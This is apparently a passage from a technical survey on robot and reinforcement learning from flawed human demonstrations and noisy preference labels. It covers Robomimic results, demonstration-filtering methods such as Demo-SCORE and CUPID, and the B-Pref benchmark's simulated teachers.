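A policy cloned from recordings of two drivers picks each driver's route half the time. An algorithm that also uses the travel times can take the first driver's road to a shared junction and the second driver's road from there. This works only if the recordings include the times, the routes meet, and someone has driven each leg well. The algorithm must also use pessimistic estimates for roads that nobody took, because it can't test whether they are slow.

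In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), Kumar, Hong and colleagues showed that offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning even with expert demonstrations, if only a few decisions are critical and many actions are good enough the rest of the time. They also showed that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data can beat a clone of an expert, especially on long tasks. A likely reason is that the noisy data includes mistakes, their consequences and how to recover from them, which are missing from the expert's demonstrations.

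If the recordings have no rewards, a reward function can be learned from a ranking. *TROFI* (2025) trains a reward function with T-REX on a ranked subset of the recordings, uses it to label the whole dataset, and then applies offline reinforcement learning.

### Using bad behaviour as a warning

Very poor data can also be useful to an agent that learns from preference labels. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that an untrained reward model has no idea that flailing about is bad, and a teacher has to spend labels on telling it so. Their method, SDP, gives the model this information in advance:

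1. Collect recordings of very poor behaviour, usually by letting an agent act at random.
2. Label every step with the lowest reward that the environment can give, and train the reward model on these labels.
3. Put the same data in the agent's memory and let it practise briefly, so that it has something new to show the teacher.
4. Continue with ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning.

The zero-reward labels in the second step are wrong whenever the random agent does something useful. In Cheetah-run, the agent's true reward never rose above 0.007 per step, so labelling everything 0 was almost correct. In Quadruped-walk, however, a few steps earned nearly 1. Muslimani and Taylor argue that the added bias is small as long as the data really are poor. Labelling recordings of learner drivers the same way would be risky, because most of what a learner does is right.

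Adding SDP to four preference-based algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks significantly improved either learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made either significantly worse. Each combination was run five times with a simulated teacher. The original algorithms had access to the same poor data, so the gain came from how SDP used it. Data from a related task worked about as well in three further tests. For example, recordings of a half-trained agent learning to stand helped another agent learn to walk.

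SDP also worked with human teachers. Sixteen people compared clips in two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum (seven people, 40 labels each) and swinging up a pole on a cart (12 people, 48 labels each). In both tasks, SDP either learned significantly faster or reached significantly better final performance than PEBBLE, the preference-based algorithm it was built on.

### Curiosity in place of a goal

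An agent with no true reward and no teacher can still beat its demonstrators if it explores and the task happens to reward exploration. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the sum of three rewards. The first is an imitation reward from a discriminator, as in GAIL. The second is a curiosity reward that grows with the error of a model trained on the demonstrations to predict what will happen next. The third is a bonus for reaching states unlike the others it has recently visited.

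They tested this method, called ILDE, on six Atari games with very little data. In BeamRider, a shooting game, the demonstration covered about 70 steps. The average scores over ten runs show which rewards mattered:

| Agent in BeamRider | Average score |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 1,918 |
| Imitation reward only | 91 |
| Imitation and bonus, without curiosity | 3,233 |
| Curiosity only | 8,524 |
| Curiosity and bonus, without imitation | 11,453 |
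| All three rewards | 11,453 |

ILDE scored six times as much as the demonstrator, but the imitation reward did not raise the average score. The demonstrator was also easier to beat than the word "expert" in the paper's title suggests, because it was an agent trained for 10 million steps, while the imitators trained for 50 million.

This changes how to read ILDE's apparent robustness to noisy demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues replaced a share of the demonstrator's actions in BeamRider with random ones:

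| Share of random actions | 0 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILDE's average score | 11,453 | 12,353 | 8,893 | 9,935 | 9,728 | 10,735 |

The score did not decline steadily as more actions were randomized, and it was higher when half the actions were random than when 5% were. Changing the weight of the curiosity reward with clean demonstrations had a similar effect, moving the score between 8,973 and 12,600. The simplest explanation is that ILDE does not depend much on the quality of the demonstrations in this game, not that it recovers the demonstrator's intentions from noisy data.

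Imitation affected the score in some other games. In BattleZone, it raised the average score from 43,708 to 59,109, although the standard deviations were above 20,000. In Krull, the score was higher without imitation.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE succeeds partly because, in the games they used, seeking novelty also tends to raise the score. The gains were smaller on four simulated robot tasks, where the two are less closely linked. On Walker2d, ILDE's return was 998, compared with 997 for curiosity alone and 879 for imitation alone (ten runs). A reward for novelty would often conflict with a job that requires repetition, such as driving the same delivery round every day.

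## How much do flawed human demonstrations harm robot learning?

In most of the tests described so far, the demonstrators were programs, such as partly trained agents. Robotics has better evidence about human flaws, because robots that handle objects often learn from people who control them remotely, and some datasets identify the operator.

The most widely used of these datasets is Robomimic, the source of the robot-arm demonstrations in Sagheb and Losey's tests. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people steer simulated robot arms with smartphones while watching a video stream. They graded two operators as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse", based on experience, and each operator supplied 50 demonstrations per task. In the Can task, the arm moves a drinks can into a bin; in the Square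 task, it fits a square nut over a peg, which takes more precision. One experienced operator supplied a separate set of 200 demonstrations per task.

The grades apply to operators, so a worse operator's best attempt still counts as "worse". But the recordings show the difference in skill. On Square, the better operators took 185 steps on average, the okay ones 265 and the worse ones 357.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. BC-RNN is behaviour cloning with a recurrent network, which uses recent states as well as the current one. BCQ is an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses among actions similar to the recorded ones.

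| Demonstrations | Plain clone | BC-RNN | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, 100 from better operators | 83.3 | 99.3 | 62.0 |
| Can, 100 from okay operators | 72.0 | 95.3 | 58.0 |
| Can, 100 from worse operators | 56.7 | 92.0 | 29.3 |
| Can, 100 better and 100 worse | 76.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 |
| Square, 100 from better operators | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Square, 100 from okay operators | 27.3 | 45.3 | 6.7 |
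| Square, 100 from worse operators | 22.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 |
| Square, 100 better and 100 worse | 46.7 | 73.3 | 15.3 |

Plain behavioral cloning scored 27 points lower on the Can task and 37 points lower on the Square task when it learned from the worse operators instead of the better ones. Adding memory to the policy nearly eliminated the difference on Can but not on Square.

Whether poor demonstrations do harm depends on what they are compared with. On the Square task, adding the worse operators' recordings to the better ones lowered the success rate of plain behavioral cloning by 12 points but raised BC-RNN's by 7. With 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, BC-RNN succeeded 84.0% of the time. For BC-RNN, the poor recordings were better than nothing, but about 11 points worse than the same number of good ones.

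These scores are also optimistic because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported its best result. Testing that often is impractical on a real robot. When they instead chose the final version or the one with the lowest validation loss, success was 10% to 100% lower.

### Offline reinforcement learning on human data

Offline reinforcement learning should suffer less from poor demonstrations than cloning, because it can use rewards to tell good actions from bad ones. In the 2021 tests, this advantage appeared mainly on machine-generated data, which came from saved versions of a reinforcement learning agent. Most versions never succeeded, while the last few succeeded 70–80% of the time. CQL, the second offline algorithm in the table, deliberately underestimates the value of actions that are missing from the data. The numbers are again success rates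 in percent over three runs.

| Data | Plain clone | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (picking up a cube), machine | 65.3 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Can, machine | 64.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can, one experienced operator | 95.3 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square, one experienced operator | 78.7 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Square, six operators | 52.7 | 14.0 | 0.7 |

CQL never beat cloning, even on machine data, so only BCQ's results support the contrast between machine and human data. BCQ may have done worse on human data partly because it had about a ninth as much data. The machine data for Can contain 585,000 steps, and the six operators' data contain about 63,000.

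A simpler test suggests that size is only part of the explanation. For the Can-Paired dataset, one experienced operator started from each of 100 positions twice, once placing the can in the bin and once throwing it aside. An algorithm trained with rewards should learn to ignore the throws. BCQ and CQL, which use rewards, succeeded 44.7% and 6.0% of the time, while BC-RNN, which does not, succeeded 70.0% of the time. The best of the six algorithms tested reached 75.3%. BC-RNN succeeds almost every time when trained only on 100 good demonstrations, so deleting the failures would have worked better than using any of the six algorithms on the full dataset.

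Before Robomimic, the best-known source of human data for offline reinforcement learning was *D4RL* (2020), a benchmark of mostly machine-generated data. Its human datasets include tasks for a simulated robotic hand, such as opening a door. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes three versions of the data for each of these tasks: 25 human demonstrations, an equal mix of human demonstrations and attempts by a policy cloned from them, and 5,000 attempts by an expert policy. A poor result with only 25 demonstrations may reflect the amount of data as much as its quality. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) still uses Robomimic's recordings, applying offline reinforcement learning to 900 of the six operators' demonstrations.

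### What makes a demonstration good to copy

A demonstration can succeed and still be hard to learn from. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, define quality by its effect on the learner: good data keep the trained policy in states that the demonstrator also visited. They prove a bound on how far the two drift apart. If $\pi_A$ is the learned policy, $\pi_E$ the demonstrator's, $\rho_A$ and $\rho_E$ the distributions of states that each visits, and $H$ the number of steps, then

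$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_A,\rho_E)\;\le\;\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_A^t}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_A(\cdot\mid s),\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The expectation measures how much the learner's actions differ from the demonstrator's at step $t$. Early differences count most because they have longer to push the robot off course. If the difference is the same at every step, the bound is proportional to $H+1$. The bound for a 350-step demonstration is then about 1.8 times the bound for a 190-step one, so slow, hesitant operators are harder to copy even if each of their actions is just as easy to predict.

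The definition only makes sense for successful demonstrations, because it doesn't measure whether the demonstrator did the task well. An operator who threw the can away exactly the same way every time would produce excellent data by this standard.

Belkhale and colleagues conclude that demonstrators should act consistently, doing much the same thing whenever they are in the same state. They also conclude that a variety of states helps only if it doesn't come from inconsistent actions. They tested this by adding two kinds of noise to scripted demonstrations. Noise in the environment knocks the robot off course, and the recording then shows the correct way back. Noise in the demonstrator's actions leads to the same variety of states, but the recorded actions are wrong. Action noise was only moderately worse than environment noise when there were many demonstrations, because the errors averaged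 out, but it was much worse when there were few (50 on the Square task).

Two skilled operators can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a post stands between a robot arm and a can. One operator steers 30° to the left of the post, the other steers 30° to the right, and both always succeed. A clone that minimizes squared error learns the average, 0°, and drives the arm into the post. A clone that can represent both options may still switch between them. If it picks a side at random at each of the first four steps, while the two routes still overlap, it has only a one in eight chance of picking the same side every time. Memory helps because the policy can continue in the direction it has already turned. This may be one reason BC-RNN did so well with mixed operators. When Mandlekar and colleagues made BC-RNN predict a single action instead of a mixture of several, its success on the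 six operators' data fell, by 58% on a task with two arms.

Consistency is hard to measure, however. Belkhale and colleagues grouped similar states in Robomimic and calculated how much the actions varied within each group:

| Square demonstrations | Success of a clone | Variance of actions | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 58% | 0.073 | 150 steps |
| Better operators | 36% | 0.062 | 190 steps |
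| Okay operators | 12% | 0.099 | 250 steps |
| Worse operators | 2% | 0.061 | 350 steps |

The worse operators' demonstrations had the lowest variance but produced by far the worst clone. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that these operators grasped different parts of the nut instead of its handle, and suspect that a measure based on single steps misses such differences in strategy. Demonstration length predicted success better than variance did. These clones also did much worse than those Mandlekar and colleagues trained on the same recordings (2% against 22% for the worse operators), so the measured harm depends heavily on how researchers train and score the policy.

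### Letting the robot's failures pick the demonstrations

People can't always tell which strategies a robot will struggle to copy. An operator may easily pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, while the robot usually drops it. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time with one grasp and 60% with another, and learns to use each equally often, it will succeed 77.5% of the time overall. Removing every demonstration of the second grasp would raise this to 95%.

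Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, use the robot's own attempts to find the unreliable demonstrations. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has five steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and save several versions during training.
2. Let each saved version attempt the task, and record whether each attempt succeeds.
3. For every version except the last, train a small classifier to predict from a single state whether the attempt will succeed. Keep the classifier that predicts the last version's results best.
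4. Average the classifier's predictions over each demonstration. Drop the demonstration if its average is below the average for the attempts that the classifier learned from.
5. Train a new policy on what is left.

Testing the classifier on attempts from a different version keeps it from learning chance patterns found in only one set of attempts. Without this check, average success on a variant of the Square task fell from 94.4% to 88.5%.

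For that task, the researchers mixed demonstrations from Robomimic's experienced operator with ones from two scripted strategies that grasp the nut elsewhere. Demo-SCORE removed 16% to 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. This raised average success over six mixtures from 79.9% to 94.4%, with 256 attempts for each mixture. Average success was 88.2% when the researchers instead kept all the demonstrations and added the robot's successful attempts. Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0% when the earlier versions made only 10 attempts each.

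All the tests on a real two-armed robot used human demonstrations. Success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks, with 30 attempts per policy. For the task of picking up a strawberry, Demo-SCORE mostly removed demonstrations in which the robot approached it from above. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the data included 124 demonstrations from volunteers and 100 from experts. The original policy never finished this task, while the one trained after filtering finished it 20% of the time.

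Demo-SCORE learns which states tend to precede failure, but these states may not cause it. If a robot often fails when the cup starts near the edge of the table, the classifier may reject the demonstrations that start there, which the robot needs most. Chen, Lessing and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reduce the range of states the policy covers.

### Scoring demonstrations by predictability or influence

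Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score demonstrations without running the robot. Their method, DemInf, measures how much a state reveals about the action:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the entropy of the actions over the whole dataset and $H(A\mid S)$ is the entropy that remains once the state is known. Suppose there are two equally common states, and operators always go left in the first and right in the second. Then $H(A)$ is 1 bit and $H(A\mid S)$ is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If operators take the opposite action one time in five in each state, the mutual information falls to 0.28 bits. It is 0 if they choose at random or always go left, because the action then doesn't depend on the state. DemInf compresses states and actions with neural networks, estimates each step's contribution to the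 mutual information from its nearest neighbours, and drops the demonstrations with the lowest average contributions.

A robot that stands still is very predictable, so DemInf may favour demonstrations with long pauses. It can also rate a useful but varied strategy as poor.

Other methods estimate how each demonstration affects the policy. An *influence function* approximates what would happen if one training example had slightly more weight, without retraining. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply this to the robot's success. After training on everything, they let the robot attempt the task and score each demonstration ξ by

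$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb E_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

where τ is an attempt, $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and ψ estimates how much extra weight on the demonstrated pair $(s,a)$ would make the robot's action $a'$ more likely. A demonstration gains credit for encouraging the actions in successful attempts and loses it for encouraging those in failures. If a demonstration contributes 0.2 to each of 60 successes and 0.5 to each of 40 failures, its total is 12 − 20 = −8, so it does more harm than good.

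CUPID can learn from failures alone. In one real-robot test, operators demonstrated moving a bin under a shelf, sliding it two thirds of the time and lifting it the rest. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight in the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed, so Demo-SCORE had no successes to learn from. CUPID favoured the lifting demonstrations, and the new policies succeeded in 84–88% of 25 attempts. DemInf rated the lifting demonstrations lower because they varied more, and its policy kept sliding the bin.

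The QoQ method in *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) can use attempts by the robot but doesn't need them. It uses a few demonstrations of the desired behaviour as examples. A training pair scores highly if learning from it would change the network in nearly the same direction as learning from one of these examples. QoQ scores each pair by its best match rather than its average match, because an example of grasping gives little information about how to reach. It then averages the scores over each demonstration, because picking single steps would select too many moments of grasping and too few of everything else.

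The table compares the four methods. The tasks and policies differ, so the gains don't rank them.

| Method | What it needs | Share removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo-SCORE | Attempts that include successes and failures | 16–67% on Square mixtures | 94.4%, against 79.9% with all data (256 attempts per mixture) |
| DemInf | Successful demonstrations only | Various shares on Robomimic; half on real robots | Can: over 10 points better than all data (3 runs, 200 attempts each) |
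| CUPID | Attempts with known outcomes | Half on a real task, pulling a book from a shelf | 84%, against 44% before filtering (25 attempts) |
| QoQ | A few good examples | Half of Can-Paired | Up to 23.2% better than selecting by similarity (5 runs) |

QoQ's setting on Can-Paired was easier than the others in that the bad half of the demonstrations consists of outright failures, and Lee, Min and colleagues gave the method the number of demonstrations to keep.

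### When removing data hurts

Agia and colleagues found that the best amount of data to remove varies widely between tasks. Using the Robomimic recordings of operators with mixed skill, they trained diffusion policies, which can represent several ways of doing a task. On Lift, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. On the two-armed task, a policy trained on less than a third of the 300 demonstrations, selected by a version of CUPID that also penalized erratic ones, beat a published policy trained on all of them. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

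Hejna and colleagues, however, got better results by filtering the Square dataset with DemInf than by training on all of it. They used a simpler network, which probably had more trouble with conflicting strategies. If so, the same recordings can harm one policy and help another, and a dataset filtered for an older algorithm may lack data that a newer one could use.

Human grades are also an unreliable guide to which demonstrations to remove. DemInf kept more of those from highly graded operators than CUPID did, but the policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better.

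Filtering out bad demonstrations is less useful when the dataset is small. For a real-world task of putting a pen in a cup, Hejna and colleagues had 60 demonstrations, half of them deliberately bad. The robot did slightly better when trained on all 60 than on the 30 that DemInf chose (15 attempts each), though those 30 worked far better than a random 30. The bad demonstrations probably still taught the network to interpret its camera images.

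Scoring demonstrations one at a time can also lead to removing too many. If only two demonstrations show how to recover from a dropped pen, each looks dispensable while the other is present, and a method that ignores this overlap may delete both. Agia and colleagues list this among CUPID's limitations, along with needing about as much computation as training the policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which includes a chapter on CUPID, still leaves open which properties of a dataset make filtering worthwhile.

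Chen, Lessing and colleagues recommend filtering demonstrations for the final stage of training on a particular task, and keeping a wide range of data for the general training before it. Filtering still seems to help after general training. Agia and colleagues found that π0, a large pretrained robot model, performed better when fine-tuned on demonstrations that CUPID had selected for a much smaller policy than when fine-tuned on the unfiltered set.

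## How does the B-Pref benchmark simulate irrational teachers, and what did it find?

Preference labels are harder to reuse than recorded demonstrations, because an agent that learns from preferences keeps producing new behaviour for the teacher to judge. Each run of each algorithm therefore needs its own labels. With 20,000 labels per run, ten runs and six kinds of teacher, testing one algorithm on one task takes 1.2 million labels. A person who gave one every five seconds would need more than 1,600 hours.

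Lee and colleagues built the B-Pref benchmark (2021) around simulated teachers. These programs compute labels from a reward function that the researchers know, so the researchers can also calculate how well the agent did, which is impossible when the reward exists only in a person's head. Earlier studies had simulated perfect teachers, but B-Pref's teachers make errors that researchers can switch on and adjust.

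### How the simulated teacher labels a pair

The program, called SimTeacher, takes two segments of $H$ steps each and does the following:

1. It adds up the true reward in each segment. If both totals are below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the pair.
2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it returns a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random from the Boltzmann formula.
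4. It reverses that preference with probability ε and returns the result.

In place of each segment's plain total, the formula in step 3 uses a weighted total reward,

$$G(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,H-t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

The last step of the clip has full weight, and earlier steps count for less if this γ is below 1, which is the reverse of how the usual discount factor works.

The perfect teacher, the Oracle, has an infinite β, a γ of 1 and no slips or thresholds. Each of the other five teachers changes one setting. Suppose that segment A earns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 (a total of 3) and segment B earns 0, 1 and 1.8 (a total of 2.8):

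| Teacher | Changed setting | Human failing or habit | Label for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | None | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Unreliable judgement of close pairs | A with probability 0.55 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Slips | A with probability 0.9 |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, here 0.5 | Declares near ties | Tie |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, here 4 | Won't compare two bad clips | Pair discarded |
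| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Remembers mainly the end | B |

The Myopic teacher scores A at 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0 = 2.52 and B at 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 1.8 = 2.7. If each teacher judged this pair a thousand times, Stoc would choose A about 550 times and Mistake about 900 times, but Myopic would choose B every time. Of the six teachers, only Myopic makes a systematic error. Equal and Skip sometimes withhold a preference but never give the wrong one.

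The thresholds in the table are only for illustration. In the benchmark they follow the agent's progress, because tasks differ in the scale of their rewards:

$$\delta = 0.1\times\frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of a full run and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current agent's average return, so the threshold is a tenth of what an average clip earns. If the agent earns 600 in a run of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 30 and the threshold is 3. Skip therefore discards very few clips from an agent with steady behaviour. The rule drops pairs in which both clips are poor, although Lee and colleagues describe it in their discussion of the results as dropping pairs with similar behaviour.

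For reproducing the teachers, the code that Lee and colleagues released is a better source of settings than the paper's supplement. The supplement lists the Mistake teacher's ε as 0, but the code and the main text both give 0.1. The code calls the Stoc teacher "Noisy".

### Tasks and scores

In two of the four tasks, both from the DeepMind Control Suite, a simulated robot has to walk on two legs (Walker-walk) or four (Quadruped-walk). The other two come from Meta-world, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The arm has to press a button (Button Press) or push an object into a hole (Sweep Into). All four tasks have *dense* rewards, meaning nearly every step earns some score, and the agent receives readings such as joint angles instead of camera images.

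B-Pref's main measure is the normalized return, which is the agent's true return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. An agent that earns 720 where the comparison agent earns 900 scores 0.8. For the robot arm, B-Pref uses success rates instead of returns. Scores can exceed 1 because a learned reward is sometimes easier to learn from than the true one.

Lee and colleagues ran each test ten times and reported the *interquartile mean*, which is the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the runs. This keeps one extreme result from distorting a comparison, but it can also hide failures, which matter in a benchmark meant to measure robustness. If eight runs score 0.9 and two score 0, the interquartile mean is 0.9, while the plain mean is 0.72. The supplement also gives plain means and medians.

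### PrefPPO and PEBBLE

B-Pref compares two algorithms. One, PrefPPO, is the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer way of training the policy, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO learns from the agent's latest behaviour, then discards it. This wastes data, but it suits a reward model that keeps changing, because the agent never trains on outdated scores.

*PEBBLE* (2021), an earlier method by three of the same researchers, stores the agent's past behaviour and repeatedly learns from it using the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm. It adds two steps that make this practical.

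The first is *unsupervised pre-training*. A new agent moves at random, so all its clips look much alike and the teacher's labels carry little information. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore before it asks for any labels (for 10,000 steps in B-Pref). During this time the agent's reward is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states visited so far. The reward is high in states unlike the others, so the agent learns to do a variety of things.

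The other step is *relabelling*, in which PEBBLE recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. Each stored reward was predicted by the reward model in use at the time, so it can become outdated. If an early model gave a stumble 0.6 and the current one gives it 0.1, an agent trained on the old figure would keep learning to stumble. Abdelkareem and colleagues note that relabelling takes a lot of computation.

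To make the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same pre-training as PEBBLE and the same way of choosing clips to show the teacher. PEBBLE still did better in most tests, and its lead was largest on the robot-arm tasks.

### What wrong labels cost

Both algorithms did fairly well when every label was correct (Oracle, Equal and Skip) and often did badly when some were wrong (Mistake and Stoc). The B-Pref paper shows its scores as charts, but Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, reran the benchmark with its code and printed the numbers. They averaged normalized return over the whole of training and took the plain mean of ten runs, so their scores also penalize slow learning. These are their results for PEBBLE at the largest number of labels they tested on each task:

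| Task | Labels | Oracle | Mistake | Stoc | Myopic | Skip | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Quadruped-walk | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Sweep Into | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The standard deviations range from 0.13 to 0.28, so a difference of a few hundredths in one row means little.

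Abdelkareem and colleagues summarize B-Pref as showing that both algorithms work well only when the teacher makes no errors. This fits PEBBLE on Quadruped but is too strong for Walker, where the Mistake teacher lowered the score by only 0.09. On Quadruped with 2,000 labels, PrefPPO's score fell 19%, from 1.1 with the Oracle teacher to 0.89 with Mistake, while PEBBLE's fell 41%. PrefPPO's score did not fall with the Stoc teacher. The algorithm that scores highest with accurate labels therefore does not always lose the least when labels contain errors.

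The Mistake teacher had the lowest score on every task, probably because it mislabels obvious pairs more often than Stoc does. When two clips differ by 5 in total reward, Mistake picks the worse one 10% of the time, compared with 0.7% for Stoc. Wrong labels on such pairs distort the reward model most.

Stoc's error rate depends on the scale of the rewards. It chooses the better of A and B 55% of the time, but would do so 88% of the time if every reward were ten times larger, even for the same task and clips. Lee and colleagues adapted the thresholds of Equal and Skip to each task's rewards but kept β at 1 throughout. Meta-world rewards go up to 10 per step, compared with 1 in the Control Suite, which may be why Stoc did no harm on Button Press.

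An accurate model of the teacher didn't prevent the damage either. PEBBLE did far better on Quadruped with the Oracle than with Stoc, even though Stoc follows exactly the formula that the reward model assumes and the Oracle departs from it by never making an error. In theory, how often Stoc errs shows how large the reward gaps are, as in Chan and colleagues' choice between two options. But measuring a gap that way takes dozens of judgements of the same pair, and a teacher in B-Pref hardly ever sees a pair twice.

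### Do more labels make up for the errors?

The Mistake teacher's errors are random, so more labels should compensate for them. If it flips 10% of labels, an agent should need about 1.56 times as many labels as it would from an error-free teacher, so 1,000 labels from Mistake would be worth about 640 correct ones.

On Walker the estimate is about right. PEBBLE scored 0.76 with 1,000 labels from Mistake, compared with 0.74 for 500 labels from the Oracle and 0.85 for 1,000. On Quadruped it is badly wrong:

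| Labels on Quadruped-walk | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Mistake | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Stoc | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Equal | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.1 |

Here 2,000 labels from Mistake should have been worth 1,280 correct ones, but they did no better than 500. With very few labels, the teacher's errors made no clear difference. With more labels, the Oracle's agent improved, but the other two hardly did.

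One possible reason is that a neural network can memorize individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out. Another is that errors compound, because a bad reward model leads the agent into bad behaviour, and the teacher then has only bad behaviour to compare. The B-Pref experiments don't directly test either explanation.

Lee and colleagues tested one simple defence, *label smoothing*, which trains the reward model on slightly uncertain labels, (0.95, 0.05) instead of (1, 0). On Walker, with 500 labels from Mistake and five runs, the gain was marginal. A short calculation suggests that this is because smoothing barely weakens wrong labels. A label pulls on the predicted gap between two segments with a strength equal to the difference between the predicted probability and the label. If the reward model correctly puts segment 1 ahead by 5, it predicts a probability of 0.993 that segment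 1 is preferred. A wrong label gives segment 1 a value of 0 and pulls with a strength of 0.993. Smoothing raises the value to 0.05, which reduces the strength only to 0.943.

The test covered only one task, and the smoothed labels correspond to a flip rate of 5%, half the teacher's real rate, so it doesn't rule out smoothing in general. More elaborate methods try to identify the wrong labels.

### Why ties can be worth more than perfect choices

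Lee and colleagues found that Equal and Skip were more useful than the Oracle on hard tasks such as Quadruped. The rerun by Metcalf and colleagues supports this finding, at least for Equal. Across B-Pref's four tasks and all the label budgets, PEBBLE scored higher with Equal than with the Oracle in 18 of 19 combinations, and higher with Skip in 14. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but Equal would be unlikely to score higher in 18 of 19 by chance.

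This is probably because a perfect choice hides how close the two clips were. The Oracle gives the same label whether one clip is ahead by 0.001 or by 20, and training on that label pushes the predicted rewards apart in both cases. Labeling the clips as a tie instead trains the reward model to give them similar scores. This suggests that people who label clips should also be able to mark two as about equally good.

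Ties also help explain which clips are worth showing to a teacher. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of picking pairs on Quadruped, with 1,000 and 2,000 labels and ten runs each:

- *Disagreement* picks the pairs on which three separately trained reward models differ most.
- *Entropy* picks the pairs for which a single model's prediction is closest to even.
- *Coverage* picks pairs that are as different from one another as possible.
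- *Uniform* picks pairs at random.

Suppose three models each give segment 1 a 50% chance of being preferred. Entropy-based sampling would select this pair, but disagreement-based sampling would not, because their predictions are identical. If the models predicted 90%, 50% and 10%, both methods would select it.

Selecting queries by disagreement or entropy worked best, while coverage was slower than uniform selection and no better. With the Equal teacher, disagreement and entropy led to more ties than the other methods but still produced better agents. A tie seems to be more useful when the reward model can't predict the preference than a clear answer it could already predict.

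The timing of the questions mattered less. Asking twice or half as many at the start brought no large gain over asking the same number in every session. That test used the Oracle, so it does not show whether a careless teacher's labels do more harm early or late.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Changing one setting at a time shows which error hurt performance, but real people can be careless and forgetful at once. The code allows combinations, so a teacher could have both β = 1 and ε = 0.1, and would then choose A over B 54% of the time. But some combinations would behave oddly because SimTeacher uses the full reward of each clip to check for ties. A teacher that was both Myopic and Equal would forget the start of a clip when choosing but still count it when checking for a tie.

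Lee and colleagues also set the error rates by hand instead of fitting them to human labels, so B-Pref doesn't show how well these settings match real people. They tested each type of error at only one strength. B-Pref therefore compares a perfect teacher with one that makes mistakes 10% of the time, but can't show whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point between 0% and 10%.

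Systematic error is only a small part of the benchmark, and the Myopic teacher is probably an easy case. With γ = 0.9, it gives the first half of a 50-step clip only 7% of the total weight. This hardly matters for a walking robot, whose last few steps look much like its first. It would matter more if a robot knocked over a glass at the start of a clip and then set down a plate neatly.

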